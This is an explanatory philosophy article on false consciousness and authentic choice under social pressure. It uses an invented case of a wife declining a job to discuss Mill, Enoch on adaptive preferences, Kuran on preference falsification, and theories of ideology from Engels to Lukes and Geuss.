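# False consciousness and authentic choice under social pressure

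## Why is a choice made under social pressure hard to interpret?

False consciousness is a term from social theory for false or distorted beliefs that an unjust social order produces and that help keep that order in place. The problem behind the term comes up whenever people choose what those around them wanted them to choose. They may be doing what they value, giving in to pressure, or acting on a desire they learned because their neighbours would tolerate nothing else. An authentic choice expresses what the person values, and not only what others have imposed. Whether a choice is authentic matters because morality and law often treat a person's own choice as close to final.

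In an invented case, Ruth is a married woman in a small town where relatives disapprove of wives who work. A clinic offers her a front-desk job. Her mother-in-law has let her know what people think of such women, and two of her sisters-in-law have stopped visiting a cousin who took a job at the bank. Ruth turns the job down. When a friend asks why, she says she prefers to stay at home.

If the friend takes Ruth at her word, the friend overlooks the relatives' part in her polite refusal, and the next wife with a job offer will hear that Ruth was happy at home. If the friend decides that Ruth cannot really mean it, the friend is telling a competent adult that she does not know her own mind. Somebody else will then have to say what Ruth wants, and may feel entitled to arrange her life accordingly.

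The philosopher David Enoch, in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), thinks everyone should start by accepting both that consent matters a great deal and that it is suspect. Handing a wallet to an armed robber, even enthusiastically, does not make the wallet the robber's. People living under oppression sometimes consent to its terms, and their consent can be a sign of how deep the oppression goes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy, or governing one's own life, as a barrier to unchecked paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own good. People who lack autonomy, such as young children, invite care and pity, and others take charge of them. Saying that Ruth's choice is not her own therefore weakens one of her protections against such interference.

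Enoch thinks we can at least avoid the insult. On his view, we can judge that a choice is not fully a person's own, because of her situation or the people who put her in it, without implying that she has any less agency or moral responsibility. That seems right about the judgement itself, but it helps Ruth less once a brother or a social worker acts on that judgement. Enoch leaves the question of what to do with such judgements to a separate, political discussion.

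### Mill on custom and consent

John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that society can tyrannise over people without passing a law. He thought public opinion usually carries lighter penalties than the law but is harder to escape, reaching further into daily life and "enslaving the soul itself". In the third chapter, he says that people therefore ask what suits their position or what others of their station usually do. Only customary inclinations occur to them, so they are not giving up any of their own to follow custom. Even in their pleasures "they like in crowds". On this account, Ruth could be sincere and still never have asked herself whether she would like the job.

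In the same book, Mill writes that "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". Near the end of the fourth chapter he discusses the Mormon settlers in America, who practised polygamy and whom one writer of the day wanted to civilise from outside. Mill detested the institution, calling it a "riveting of the chains" of half the community and a direct breach of the principle of liberty. He still opposed intervention, partly because he considered the marriages as voluntary for the women as any other kind of marriage. Custom, he explained, teaches women "to think marriage the one thing needful", so many would rather be one of several wives than no wife at all. This pressure fits the social tyranny he describes in his first chapter, yet he still counts the women's consent as a reason not to intervene.

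Enoch calls this a disturbing failure, and a rare one for Mill. He objects that Mill treats the women's consent as settling the matter, without asking what conditions shaped their will. He does not dispute Mill's conclusion itself, since he finds it far from obvious whether a state should intervene. In a footnote he offers two kinder readings. Mill may have meant that polygamy was not clearly worse than his own readers' monogamous marriages, which would make the passage more an attack on Victorian marriage than a defence of Mormon marriage. Or he may have meant that, under such unjust background conditions, a polygamous marriage could be a woman's best option. Enoch finds both points better than the first reading but still inadequate, because a woman's choosing the best of her options does not excuse how bad those options were.

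Mill did not treat consent as entirely settling the matter. He said the settlers must allow "perfect freedom of departure" to anyone dissatisfied, and outsiders should hold back only so long as the sufferers do not ask them for help. But a right to leave does little for a woman who would lose her home and everyone she knows by using it. And silence is poor evidence of satisfaction where complaint is dangerous, as Mill himself argued ten years later.

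In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill answers the objection that women accept the rule of men voluntarily. He replies that many did not, since women had protested in print and thousands had recently petitioned Parliament for the vote. Nobody could know how many more had the same wish but kept it to themselves, because they were brought up to repress it. Hardly any wife dared to take her husband to court for injuring her, because even if she proved her case, she went back under his power afterwards. Men also wanted women to be willing subjects, not merely obedient ones, and used "the whole force of education" to make them so.

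In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill asks whether strangers may coerce a distant community. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he asks whether women's acquiescence justifies men's power over them. One can answer no to both, but the books are barely compatible, because his earlier remark that everyone directly interested appeared to be satisfied does not fit with the later book. Ruth's friend faces the same two questions, about what the refusal reveals about Ruth and what anybody may do about it. A confident answer to the first does not settle the second.

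### What an observer can learn from a refusal

Ruth's refusal of the job is an action that the clinic can see. It is also a choice, since she took one of the options she thought she had. A preference is a ranking of options, which can include options nobody has offered her. Consent differs from all of these because it changes what other people may do. Enoch quotes the legal theorist Heidi Hurd's line that it turns "a theft into a gift, and a trespass into a dinner party". Ruth has given nobody permission for anything. If her relatives later cite her refusal as proof that she accepts their rule about wives, they are presenting a choice as consent.

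Enoch mostly discusses preference, choice and consent together, because pressure can shape any of them. He adds a caution about the word "preference", since a woman who supports her community's practices may be acting on a value or a principle rather than a taste. If Ruth thinks that a mother ought to be at home, her friend would have to dispute that principle rather than ask whether Ruth would enjoy the work.

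Suppose social pressure in a town leaves women to choose between taking a job despite their relatives' disapproval and staying at home. One woman would most like to take the job with her relatives' goodwill, but prefers staying at home to taking it with their disapproval. Another would rather stay at home whatever her relatives think. Both stay at home. An observer can infer that each prefers home to the job with disapproval, but not whether either would take the job if her relatives approved.

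Enoch concludes from this kind of case that consenting to one option over another does not mean consenting to the set of options. He imagines a teenager who would most like to compose music, finds that she lacks the talent, and chooses philosophy over law. She has in some sense consented to philosophy rather than law. But if somebody had deprived her of a musical career that was open to her, her commitment to philosophy would not make the deprivation any less wrong. A person's best remaining option still deserves protection, however. A friend who forced Ruth into the clinic while the relatives went on disapproving might leave her with the outcome she ranks last.

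Ruth's statement that she prefers to stay at home can also mislead. Preference falsification is publicly expressing a preference one does not hold privately, as Ruth would be doing if she wanted the job but said otherwise to keep the peace. An adaptive preference is one formed because the alternative is unavailable or forbidden. The standard example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes. Enoch points out that if the fox leaves to eat something else but still thinks the grapes are sweet, his preference has not adapted. It becomes adaptive when he persuades himself that he would not want the grapes even if he could reach them. By that standard, Ruth's preference is adaptive only if she would now refuse the job even with everyone's approval, and came to feel that way because that approval was never likely. False consciousness concerns beliefs, such as Ruth wrongly thinking that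 wives are unfit for paid work, in a town where the unequal position of wives depends on people thinking so.

Or she may just like being at home. Her friend hears the same sentence in every case.

### Pressure and coercion

Social pressure consists of approval, disapproval or penalties from other people that make some options harder to choose than others. Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off than they are entitled to be. Whether a threat is coercive therefore depends on the baseline, meaning what the person is entitled to, and not on how much the penalty hurts. A husband who threatens to beat Ruth if she takes a job is coercing her. A sister-in-law who stops visiting is not, on the usual view that nobody is owed her company, even if Ruth minds her absence more than she would mind a fine. An employer who threatens to fire a clerk for lateness normally does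 the clerk no wrong either. People who disagree about the baseline will disagree about hard cases, such as a family that threatens to cut a daughter off altogether.

The consequences of coercion are comparatively settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Coercion*, contracts, marriages and waivers of responsibility count as void if coercion produced them. Pressure that has shaped what a person wants is more puzzling. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew on the American Philosophical Association's blog, compares the two. In the first case, a surgeon knows that a patient signed the consent form because the family threatened to cut the patient off, and does wrong by operating. In the second, a host gives a guest an ornament because she always wants others to have what they want, and she is like that because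 her family punished her whenever she sought anything for herself. Nobody is threatening her now. Her generosity is sincere, she endorses it on reflection, and in another person it might be admirable.

Pettigrew still thinks the guest does something wrong by taking the ornament, though perhaps less wrong than if the host had never offered it, and certainly less wrong than if the guest had threatened her. This intuition is faint when the gift is an ornament, but it gets stronger if one imagines the host giving away her savings or a career.

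### Autonomy and authenticity

The host may lack autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the usual requirements for autonomy into two families. Competency conditions include rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the desires a person acts on be in some sense her own. Autonomy differs from freedom, which concerns the ability to act. Ruth is less free if she wants the job but cannot bear the consequences of taking it. If the town has shaped what she wants, she may be less autonomous, even if she feels perfectly free.

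The same entry distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of being able to speak for oneself, from ideal autonomy, a condition of full authenticity that few people, if any, reach. Some of the worry that doubting Ruth's preference insults her comes from confusing the two. Someone can doubt that her preference meets the ideal and still accept that she has basic autonomy, and therefore the standing to tell others not to interfere.

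The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authenticity* (2014) describes an authentic person as someone who acts on motives that are her own and also express who she really is. This requires more than self-government, since a person can live by reasons she accepts and still find that her life does not express how she understands herself. Critics deny that people have a "true self" waiting to be discovered. Michel Foucault thought people had to create themselves, as they would a work of art, and Richard Rorty called the discovery of an inner truth a myth. These doubts are a serious problem for anyone who claims that Ruth has a hidden true self who wants a career, but they matter less to the simpler question of whether she values the life she has chosen or is only complying.

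Enoch divides autonomy into two values, a distinction he first drew in Enoch (2017). Sovereignty is having the final say over a matter that concerns oneself. Non-alienation is living by commitments that are one's own. An example from the 2017 paper shows how they differ. Two unconscious patients arrive at a hospital needing blood transfusions. One is a Christian Scientist whose religious commitments, in Enoch's example, forbid it. Neither patient can decide anything, so they don't differ in sovereignty, but the transfusion would go against only the Christian Scientist's deep commitments. Enoch is unsure whether this makes treating her impermissible, but he is quite sure that it makes some moral difference.

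Ruth turned down the job herself, so she had the final say. A husband who rang the clinic to refuse for her would have violated her sovereignty, and so would a well-meaning friend who rang to accept. But having the final say doesn't show that she is living by her own commitments. Enoch admits that intact sovereignty may not much comfort someone whose wants formed under oppression, though he expects it to matter a lot in politics. Ruth's friend can avoid both bad responses by leaving the decision with Ruth while still wondering how she came to make it. The autonomy deficit of a preference or choice is the degree to which it falls short of being the person's own.

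### Why outside influence is not enough

The fact that Ruth's relatives caused her preference does not show that it is not hers, because the same argument would disqualify nearly everyone's preferences. Enoch observes that presumably nobody's preferences are fully self-created, yet some are autonomous. Pettigrew makes the same point about consent, arguing that outside influence lies behind almost every preference.

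A twin of Ruth's who grew up with an aunt in the city, among women with careers, might want a career herself. Her ambition would have social causes just as Ruth's reluctance does, because the people around her admired some plans and disapproved of others. If outside causes were enough to make Ruth's preference inauthentic, the twin's would be inauthentic too, and so would the opinions of anyone who told Ruth she had been listening to the wrong people. Even Mill, who wanted people to have desires of their own, did not require those desires to be free of outside influence. He thought it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before one was born, and he counted a desire as a person's own when it expressed their nature as developed and modified by their own cultivation.

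A usable test therefore has to distinguish objectionable influences from acceptable ones. It might depend on whether Ruth endorses her preference on reflection, on what the preference is for, or, as Enoch's does, on whether injustice helped to shape it.

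## What can social pressure do to a choice?

To judge whether an influence on Ruth was objectionable, we first need to know what it did to her. Her relatives may have made her hide what she wants, so that she praises home life to her friend while wishing she could take the job. They may have made her unwilling to take the job because she would lose visits and goodwill. They may have changed what she wants. Or they may have changed what she believes about the job, for instance by convincing her that children suffer when their mothers work. Several of these can happen at once, but a friend who wanted to help would need to respond to each differently.

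### Three women who decline

Suppose the clinic makes the same offer to three other women in the town. Let v be how much more a woman values having the job than staying at home, leaving aside her relatives' reaction. Let s be the penalty they would impose if she took it, measured on the same scale. A woman takes the job if v is greater than s, and s is 5 for all three women.

A has a v of 3, so she would like the job, but not enough to put up with the penalty. B has a v of −2 because she has always preferred being at home. C's v was once 3, like A's, but fell to −1 after years in which she had no chance of such a job.

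| Woman | v in the past | v now | Choice when s = 5 | Choice when s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | declines | accepts |
| B | −2 | −2 | declines | declines |
| C | 3 | −1 | declines | declines |

The clinic sees three refusals. If the relatives drop their objections, A takes the job, which shows that the penalty had stopped her. B and C still decline, so their behaviour is still the same. The clinic could offer a signing bonus, and C would accept a smaller one than B would, but only because of the figures in the example. A woman with B's history and a v of −1 would act as C does.

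To tell them apart, an observer has to know something about the past, such as what C used to say about working and when she stopped saying it. Even that may not be enough, since tastes also change for ordinary reasons. Enoch mentions that he used to love quinoa salad and is now indifferent to it.

The example treats the relatives' reaction purely as a drawback, separate from v. But people often value getting on with their families for its own sake, so it may be hard to say whether a woman who stays at home to keep the peace is giving way to pressure or acting on one of her deepest attachments.

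### Hiding a preference

A doesn't have to hide her preference. She could honestly tell a friend that she would have loved the job but can't face the rows. She falsifies her preference only if she says she never wanted the job. Sunstein (2025), in *When People Don't Say What They Think*, describes a friend who was being considered for a government post that needed Senate approval. When she asked a senator she knew why he had voted against her, he wrote back that "more people supported you than voted for you".

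In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) set out an economist's model of how people decide what to say in such a situation. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing a later book by Kuran, explains the full version with a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a person would most like society to settle on 30. Her intrinsic utility comes from the outcome itself, so it is highest if society settles there. Her expressive utility comes from speaking as her own person, and the theory assumes it is highest when she declares 30. Her reputational utility is highest when she declares the position that would get her the best treatment from other people, which might be 80.

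The 1989 model leaves intrinsic utility out of the decision. One person's declared opinion has almost no effect on what a whole society does, so she takes the outcome as given and thinks only about what speaking will do to her. If x is her private preference and y is the one she declares, she picks the y that gives the highest total of

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

where R is what she gains in reputation and N is the value to her of her integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from x.

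The stronger a person's private view, the more social pressure it takes to make her publicly support the opposite one. Suppose views on the town's rule about wives run from 0 (wives stay at home) to 1 (wives may work), and a woman must publicly side with one end or the other. Suppose also that complete honesty is worth 10 points to her, and that this value falls in proportion to the gap between her public position and her private view. A woman whose private view is 0.8 gets 8 points from speaking against the rule and 2 from defending it, so she will defend it only if that brings her more than 6 extra points in reputation. A woman at 0.6 gets 6 and 4, so anything over 2 is enough.

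Many supporters of the Shah of Iran went over to the Ayatollah Khomeini in 1978 and 1979 as the Shah weakened, but they did not all switch at once, and some held out at great risk to themselves after the Shah had fallen. Kuran points out that this does not fit an earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people give no weight to integrity and change sides as soon as it benefits them.

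The reputational part also depends on what everyone else is saying, because people on each side offer company and support to those who agree with them. One woman's silence therefore helps to keep the next one silent. In a group of ten, for example, each person might have a threshold, meaning the percentage of the group who must already be speaking out before that person will join them. If the thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent, the person at 0 speaks out regardless, but that makes only 10 per cent, which is too few for anyone else to join.

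Now suppose that one of the two people at 20 has a bad quarrel with her mother-in-law, and her threshold drops to 10. She joins, which brings dissent to 20 per cent. The other person at 20 then joins, followed by the person at 30, and so on until nine of the ten are speaking out. Only the person at 100 holds back. Open dissent has gone from 10 to 90 per cent because one person became slightly more annoyed, even though the other nine feel the same about the rule as they did before.

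Counting opinions before the quarrel would have suggested that the town supported its rule, while counting them afterwards might overstate the opposition, since the last people to join may only be avoiding trouble from the new majority. Kuran warns in *Private and Public Preferences* that a man who joins a riot against the government reveals only that he would rather riot than not.

Kuran developed the model to explain why revolutions take people by surprise but look inevitable afterwards. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left, a CIA study found his position very secure. In May 1978 the Empress was still asking who Khomeini was. Khomeini himself told close associates that spring that the Shah would suppress the unrest, and in December his aides were still looking for somewhere he could go when his permission to stay in France ran out. Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*,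 gave the same explanation for the fall of the East European governments in 1989. People there hid their dislike of the regimes, which misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

Surprise alone is fairly weak evidence for this, because intelligence agencies can be wrong for many reasons and a population can also change its mind quickly. Kuran cites better evidence from Snyder and Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and the level of collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. If people acted on their discontent whenever they felt it, the two should have risen and fallen together. Macy and Evtushenko list audience booing, crime sprees and failed share offerings among the other events that researchers have studied with related models. The mechanism therefore seems general, though it is easier to fit to a surprise afterwards than to use beforehand,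 when nobody can see the thresholds.

It is harder to say how often people hide their views in ordinary life. Econlib, an economics website, reported in 2025 on confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan. In the interviews, 88 per cent said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. The question asked whether they had ever done this, so one evasive nod at a party would count. One reader suspected that students who shade their opinions to please professors had shaded their answers too. That seems a fair worry about any face-to-face survey on whether people tell others what they want to hear.

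The model is also limited in Ruth's case because it takes private preferences as given. It can describe A, who wants the job and may say otherwise, and B, but not C, whose private preference has itself changed.

### Taking the best of bad options

When A declines the job, she is choosing the best of the options her relatives have left her, whatever she says about it afterwards. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes women in this position as "bargaining with patriarchy". Her examples include women who wear the veil, resent some of the restrictions that come with it, and value the standing and respectability it brings them. On this account, they have weighed the disadvantages of veiling against those of refusing and made a bargain, rather than accepting all of their community's views or merely submitting to force.

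The philosopher H. E. Baber argues that many people said to have adapted their preferences to deprivation are taking the best of a bad set of options, and would take something better if anyone offered it. If Baber is right about a given woman, she needs better options, and there is nothing wrong with her preferences.

Enoch accepts that many cases are like this, and shows why it matters which alternatives a preference compares. Suppose a woman in Mill's Mormon settlement agrees to become a man's third wife. An observer can't tell from the marriage alone what she prefers it to. If she prefers it to staying unmarried in the same settlement, her preference may be perfectly rational and need not have adapted to anything. If she prefers it to leaving, she may simply want to avoid losing everyone she knows, a penalty that others have unjustly imposed on her. It starts to look as though her circumstances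 have shaped what she wants only if she would choose the marriage even when she could live in a more equal society.

Enoch describes a harder case, based on reports from South Asia, of a young woman who goes without food so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She might be like A, and eat a full share tomorrow if she wouldn't lose the household's goodwill by doing so. Or she might be like C, and turn down a full share even if everyone pressed it on her. Enoch doesn't think it's obvious which description fits best. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because persuading her in-laws to leave her alone might be enough if she is like A, but would do little, at least for a while, if she is like C.

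Baber's reading has the advantage of treating people as competent, and it is probably the right place to start with a stranger. But it is a claim about what particular people would do with better options, and it can be false of some of them. Checking is difficult because one would have to lift the penalty or question a woman closely about her marriage, perhaps with her husband in the next room. Enoch warns that finding out may require an inquiry so intrusive that nobody should carry it out.

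### When the preference itself changes

The term "adaptive preference" comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, whose book *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable of the fox who stops wanting grapes he can't reach. The philosopher Donald Bruckner (2009) defines an adaptive preference as one "regimented in response to an agent's set of feasible options".

Enoch thinks this is only a first approximation, because it also includes people whose preferences have not really changed. His question about the fox also applies to A. Would she still prefer staying at home if she could take the job without any extra burden? She would not. She would start at the clinic right away, so her preference for staying at home has not adapted, however many years she has spent there.

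The words "at no extra cost" are needed because an option can be open and still not be worth taking. A fox who learns that he could get the grapes only by a dangerous climb may sensibly leave them alone while still thinking them delicious. Similarly, a woman who gives up on the clinic because the bus fare would use up her wages has not adapted her preferences.

B and C would both say yes to Enoch's question, because both would rather be at home even with everyone's blessing. Like lifting the penalty, the question rules out A but doesn't distinguish B from C. C's preference is adaptive because of its history. Unlike B, she came to rank home above the job because the job was out of reach. Enoch admits that clear cases will be harder to find than people tend to assume, and that almost any supposed case will be open to dispute.

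People can also be content with a situation without their preferences having adapted to it. Enoch cites work by the philosopher Peter Railton on patients with colostomies, whose waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. Patients with permanent colostomies are happier than they expected to be, and happier than patients with temporary ones, but they would still prefer to live without one. A researcher who measured only how satisfied the women of the town were could easily mistake A for C.

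Elster reserved the term "adaptive preference" for changes that happen without the person's awareness. He called it character planning when someone deliberately sets out to want what she can have, and he thought this more compatible with autonomy. Suppose C had seen at twenty that no clinic would take her, decided not to spend her life regretting it, and taught herself to enjoy running a house. Elster would count that as character planning. If the wish had faded while she was busy with other things, he would call her new preference adaptive.

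Enoch calls this contrast an oversimplification with some truth in it. Presumably, the truth is that a person who works on her own desires helps shape who she becomes. But a wife could deliberately work on her desires because her husband beats her whenever she looks discontented, and knowing what she was doing would hardly make the resulting desires more her own. And many harmless preferences, such as a taste for the food one grew up with, form without anyone noticing.

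### When the beliefs change

Most people who retell the fable of the fox and the grapes add that the fox decides they are sour. In that version, his preference not to eat them makes sense given his belief, and the problem is the belief.

A fourth woman, D, would value the clinic job at 3 if she knew what it was like. Her aunts have told her, falsely, that the clinic keeps its staff until nine at night. D wants her evenings with her children, so she puts v at −1 and would decline even if nobody disapproved. From outside she looks just like C. If someone shows her the rota and she sees that the shift ends at three in the afternoon, her v rises to 3, and with the penalty gone she takes the job. Showing C the rota changes nothing, because she already knew the hours.

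The fox is harder to correct than D. She formed her belief on what looked like good evidence, her aunts' word, and she drops it when better evidence comes along. The fox had no evidence that the grapes were sour. Enoch points out that their being out of reach is at most a reason to hope that they are. He still counts the fox's preference as adaptive even though it rests on a false belief, because the fox formed that belief in response to what he could not have. If someone brought the fox a ripe grape, he might find another fault with it, such as the pips.

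Hiding preferences can also spread false beliefs to people who have nothing to hide. If the women who dislike the town's rule never say so, their daughters hear only from its defenders. The daughters may grow up believing that wives who work always regret it, because every wife who would have told them otherwise kept quiet. The mothers had preferences like A's and falsified them, but the daughters may be sincere. Such beliefs are examples of false consciousness when they also help keep an unjust order in place.

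### Is it irrational to adapt?

C's v fell from 3 to −1 while the job stayed the same. Elster distrusted such changes because they happen without a person's awareness and relieve her frustration without her having judged anything. Bruckner defends adaptive preferences and cites evidence that adapting can serve people well. It seems odd to call C irrational for no longer wanting a job she was never going to get, when someone still longing for it at sixty seems to be doing worse.

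Enoch does not think an unconscious origin makes a preference irrational, since unconscious causes shape many of our preferences and perhaps all of them. He also agrees that adapting is often a very good idea, because convincing yourself that you really want the best thing available can be an important way of surviving oppression. But he thinks something is still wrong with how C's preference changed, and he explains it by distinguishing two kinds of reason.

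If someone offered you a large sum to believe that the number of stars in the universe is even, the money would give you a reason to want that belief but no reason to think it true. Similarly, a fee for fearing kittens would give you a reason to want to fear them, but it would not make them dangerous. The philosopher Derek Parfit calls these reasons state-given, meaning that they concern the benefits of being in a certain state of mind. Object-given reasons concern what the belief, fear or desire is about.

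C stopped wanting the job because wanting it hurt. That gave her a reason to get rid of the desire, but it didn't make the job any worse. She would have had an object-given reason if she had stopped wanting the job because she heard that the doctors shouted at the staff. Enoch concludes that many adaptive preferences are irrational in one respect, because people form them for the wrong kind of reason, even when adapting is sensible in another respect. He does not commit to there being an overall verdict that weighs the two together, and he notes that philosophers disagree about whether state-given reasons are always the wrong kind.

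Enoch's account seems better than a simple yes or no, since it explains why C's change looks both understandable and slightly dishonest. But Enoch says it does not follow that C is to blame, and thinks blame may depend on how hard it would have been to keep facing the truth. The failed composer who persuades herself that she would rather do philosophy anyway could perhaps have lived with her disappointment, so we might criticise her a little. A wife in the Mormon settlement, however, might find it unbearable to see her whole marriage as oppressive. An adapted preference is also not necessarily any less a person's own, since people often want things for poor reasons and those wants are still theirs.

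### Does the earlier preference have priority?

One might say that C's real preference is the 3 and that her present −1 is damage. A stronger version of this thought concerns pressure that targets a particular desire and leaves the person professing, or even feeling, its opposite, which some people call preference inversion. Suppose a girl's family wants her to stay chaste until she marries and teaches her that sex is dirty. She comes to feel a sincere aversion to it, which everyone expects to lift when she marries, but it doesn't. The teaching has outlasted its purpose and now gets in the way of a marriage that she and her family both wanted.

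People who give the earlier preference priority argue that the aversion exists only because somebody set out to suppress a desire. They think most of us, on reflection, would rather satisfy the desires we had before that treatment. They add that some inverted preferences could not survive if everybody shared them. An order of celibate priests has to recruit from families that are not celibate, so its ideal depends on other people not following it. That may be a reason to distrust the ideal as a rule for everyone, but it shows little about a particular priest, just as a dentist may have wanted to be one even though a town of only dentists could not survive.

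Critics deny that a preference has special standing just because it came first. A small child wants to eat sweets all day. Adults nag and forbid, often clumsily, and years later the same person finds the idea of eating a whole bag disgusting. It would be strange to call the child's appetite authentic and the adult a victim. On this view, calling a change an inversion assumes that one preference was correct and was subverted, when the pressure may have reflected wisdom the child did not yet have.

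The other side can reply that useful pressure tends to help people get other things they want, while harmful pressure leaves them in lasting conflict with themselves. This is a sensible test, and the newly married woman plainly has such a conflict. But C is content at home, so she passes. We could instead ask what C would want on reflection if nobody had ever pressured her, but everyone grows up under pressure, so someone would have to decide which pressures to subtract. Subtracting her relatives' disapproval might bring back the 3, but also subtracting the teacher who once told her she was clever enough for an office might remove it again.

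The critics seem right that being older does not make a preference more a person's own, since C's 3 had causes too. A preference's history still matters as evidence. C's preference changed only when the alternative closed, which gives a friend reason to ask about it, while B's history gives no such reason. C might answer that she is glad she stopped wanting the job.

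## What is false consciousness, and is there evidence for it?

D's aunts had given her the wrong hours for the clinic, so she was only misinformed. She would be a candidate for false consciousness if she had turned the job down because she believed wives were unfit for paid work, since the town's rule about wives depends on beliefs like that.

Social theorists wanted false consciousness to explain why most people go along with an unjust order, even though it often harms far more people than it benefits. Rosen's *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology* quotes the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich, who wanted to know why most hungry people don't steal and most exploited people don't strike, rather than why some do. False consciousness is one possible answer, but it is contested, since people can also obey because they are afraid or because nobody else is resisting.

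### From Engels to Lukes

Karl Marx never used the phrase "false consciousness". It comes from his collaborator Friedrich Engels, who used it in a July 1893 letter, ten years after Marx's death, thanking a fellow socialist for a book (*Engels to Franz Mehring*). Engels admitted that he and Marx had neglected to explain how economic conditions turn into ideas. A thinker produces ideology consciously, he wrote, "but with a false consciousness", because he does not know the real motives driving him. Baumann (2025), in *Marx and the missing theory of ideology*, argues that Marx had no developed theory of ideology, only elements of three different accounts.

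Engels had in mind a theologian or philosopher who answers earlier books with new ones and sees history as a series of intellectual victories, in which Luther overcomes Catholicism and Adam Smith overcomes the mercantilists. Engels joked that, on this view, Richard the Lionheart could have spared Europe five hundred years of misery by introducing free trade instead of going on crusade. He does not mention people accepting their own oppression in the passage. Some philosophers still follow the letter and use "false consciousness" for any mistake about why one believes something. Wilson, in *Why They Know Not What They Do*, objects that this would include all sorts of harmless beliefs, such as a person's belief that her mother loves her.

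The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács applied the idea to whole classes in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). He distinguished what workers actually think, which one could find out by asking them, from the consciousness he "imputed" to them, meaning the thoughts they would have if they fully understood their economic position and interests. Workers may never have had those thoughts. Lukács could therefore say that a class was mistaken about its own situation, but somebody had to work out what the class would think if it were not mistaken, and he gave the Communist Party a leading part in that.

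According to Rosen, Lukács claimed that Marxists could see past everyone else's distortions because they took the standpoint of the proletariat, the class that would abolish classes. Few people now accept this. Rosen thinks critics don't need such a privileged position, since all of us sometimes decide that we were wrong to think or feel as we did, and we can in principle judge others the same way. But critics then have to give reasons, and the reasons may be bad. If ideology shapes everyone in a society, it presumably shapes the critics too. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, suggest studying people who managed to see through a prevailing view, such as the first British abolitionists. These people tended to be privileged enough to survive being shut out by their neighbours, which may help to explain how they were able to question what others accepted.

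The sociologist Steven Lukes restated the idea as a claim about power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Some political scientists had measured power by who wins open disputes, and others had added that a group can win by keeping a dispute off the agenda. Lukes proposed a third dimension, the power to shape what people believe and want so that they have no grievance to raise. In Ruth's town, a husband who overrules his wife about the job has the first kind of power. If she knows better than to bring it up, he has the second. If it has never occurred to her that a wife might work, Lukes would suspect the third. The third is the hardest to observe because she has no complaint to record, so an observer has to argue that she would otherwise have wanted something else.

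In *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, Roberts (2024) calls the version of false consciousness that people meet most often "Ideology 101". It holds that dominated people have an interest in overturning their society, but a distorted picture of that society hides this interest from them, so only a false belief stands in their way. Roberts considers this version a very poor guide. It leaves out many other obstacles, including the police.

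### What it takes for consciousness to be false

Most later writers follow the philosopher Raymond Geuss, who distinguished three kinds of criticism in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). Epistemic criticism concerns what people believe and how good their grounds are. Functional criticism concerns the belief's effects, especially whether it helps sustain an unjust order. Genetic criticism concerns how people came to hold the belief and whether they could keep holding it if they knew its origins.

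Wilson illustrates all three with the case of Mary Ward, the founding president of the Women's National Antisuffrage League in Britain. Ward believed that women were naturally deficient in political judgement and did not need the vote to remedy the injustices they suffered. These beliefs led her to write an influential manifesto, *An Appeal Against Female Suffrage* (1889), and so helped to keep women from voting. She had formed them when she could observe hardly any women in politics and knew little about how the law still held back working-class women.

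A critic who shows only one of these things has not shown false consciousness. D's belief about the clinic's hours was false, but the town's rule did not depend on it. Rosen similarly argues that the mistaken belief that comets foretold disaster had political consequences, but that these alone did not make it ideological. A belief can also support an unjust order and be true. If a woman correctly believes that her neighbours will shun her for working, her belief helps to keep the rule going.

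A bad origin is not enough either. Rosen imagines a society whose members correctly believe that the earth goes round the sun, but believe it because they identify the sun with their king and the earth with his subjects. Rosen would still consider the belief a candidate for ideology, presumably because it flatters the king. On Geuss's view, as The New York Review of Books reports it, a belief's origin matters because bad origins are likely to produce false beliefs. A suspicious history is therefore a good reason to check whether a belief is true, but it does not prove the belief false.

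A belief can be false, harmful and badly formed by coincidence. Wilson imagines that Ward picked up a note at school saying that women are bad at politics. Somebody had scribbled it during a sudden religious epiphany, and each child who found it dropped it again for the next one. Ward's belief would meet all three conditions, but the story wouldn't explain why so many other Victorian women agreed with her. To count as false consciousness, beliefs must also come from the social order in some regular way.

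False consciousness may also take different forms in different lives. Like Ward, Maud Simkins, a wage-earner, campaigned against votes for women and believed that women are domestic by nature. But she also feared that politics would become a third burden for women who already earned wages and kept house. Wilson treats both women as cases of false consciousness but insists that their situations differed. Simkins may have been wrong about the vote, but she had a reasonable complaint about how much working women had to do, which someone who dismissed her whole position as ideology would miss.

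### Fear, and waiting for others

People can obey a social order they don't believe in. Rosen compares them to hostages held by a lone gunman. Each hostage may know that they could overpower him together, but they can't coordinate, so they all sit still. Someone watching through a window would be wrong to conclude that the hostages thought the gunman had a right to be there.

Suppose that 1,000 women in a district would each gain 100 points, on some scale, if the rule about wives disappeared, and that a woman who openly defies it loses 5. If one more defiant woman raises the chance of ending the rule by one in a thousand, her expected gain from defiance is only 0.1 points, so she stays quiet. If every woman reasons this way, they all stay quiet, even though by acting together each would have gained 100 points and lost only 5. This is the free-rider problem. There is also an assurance problem,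 since a woman might be willing to lose 5 points but want to know first that the others will join her.

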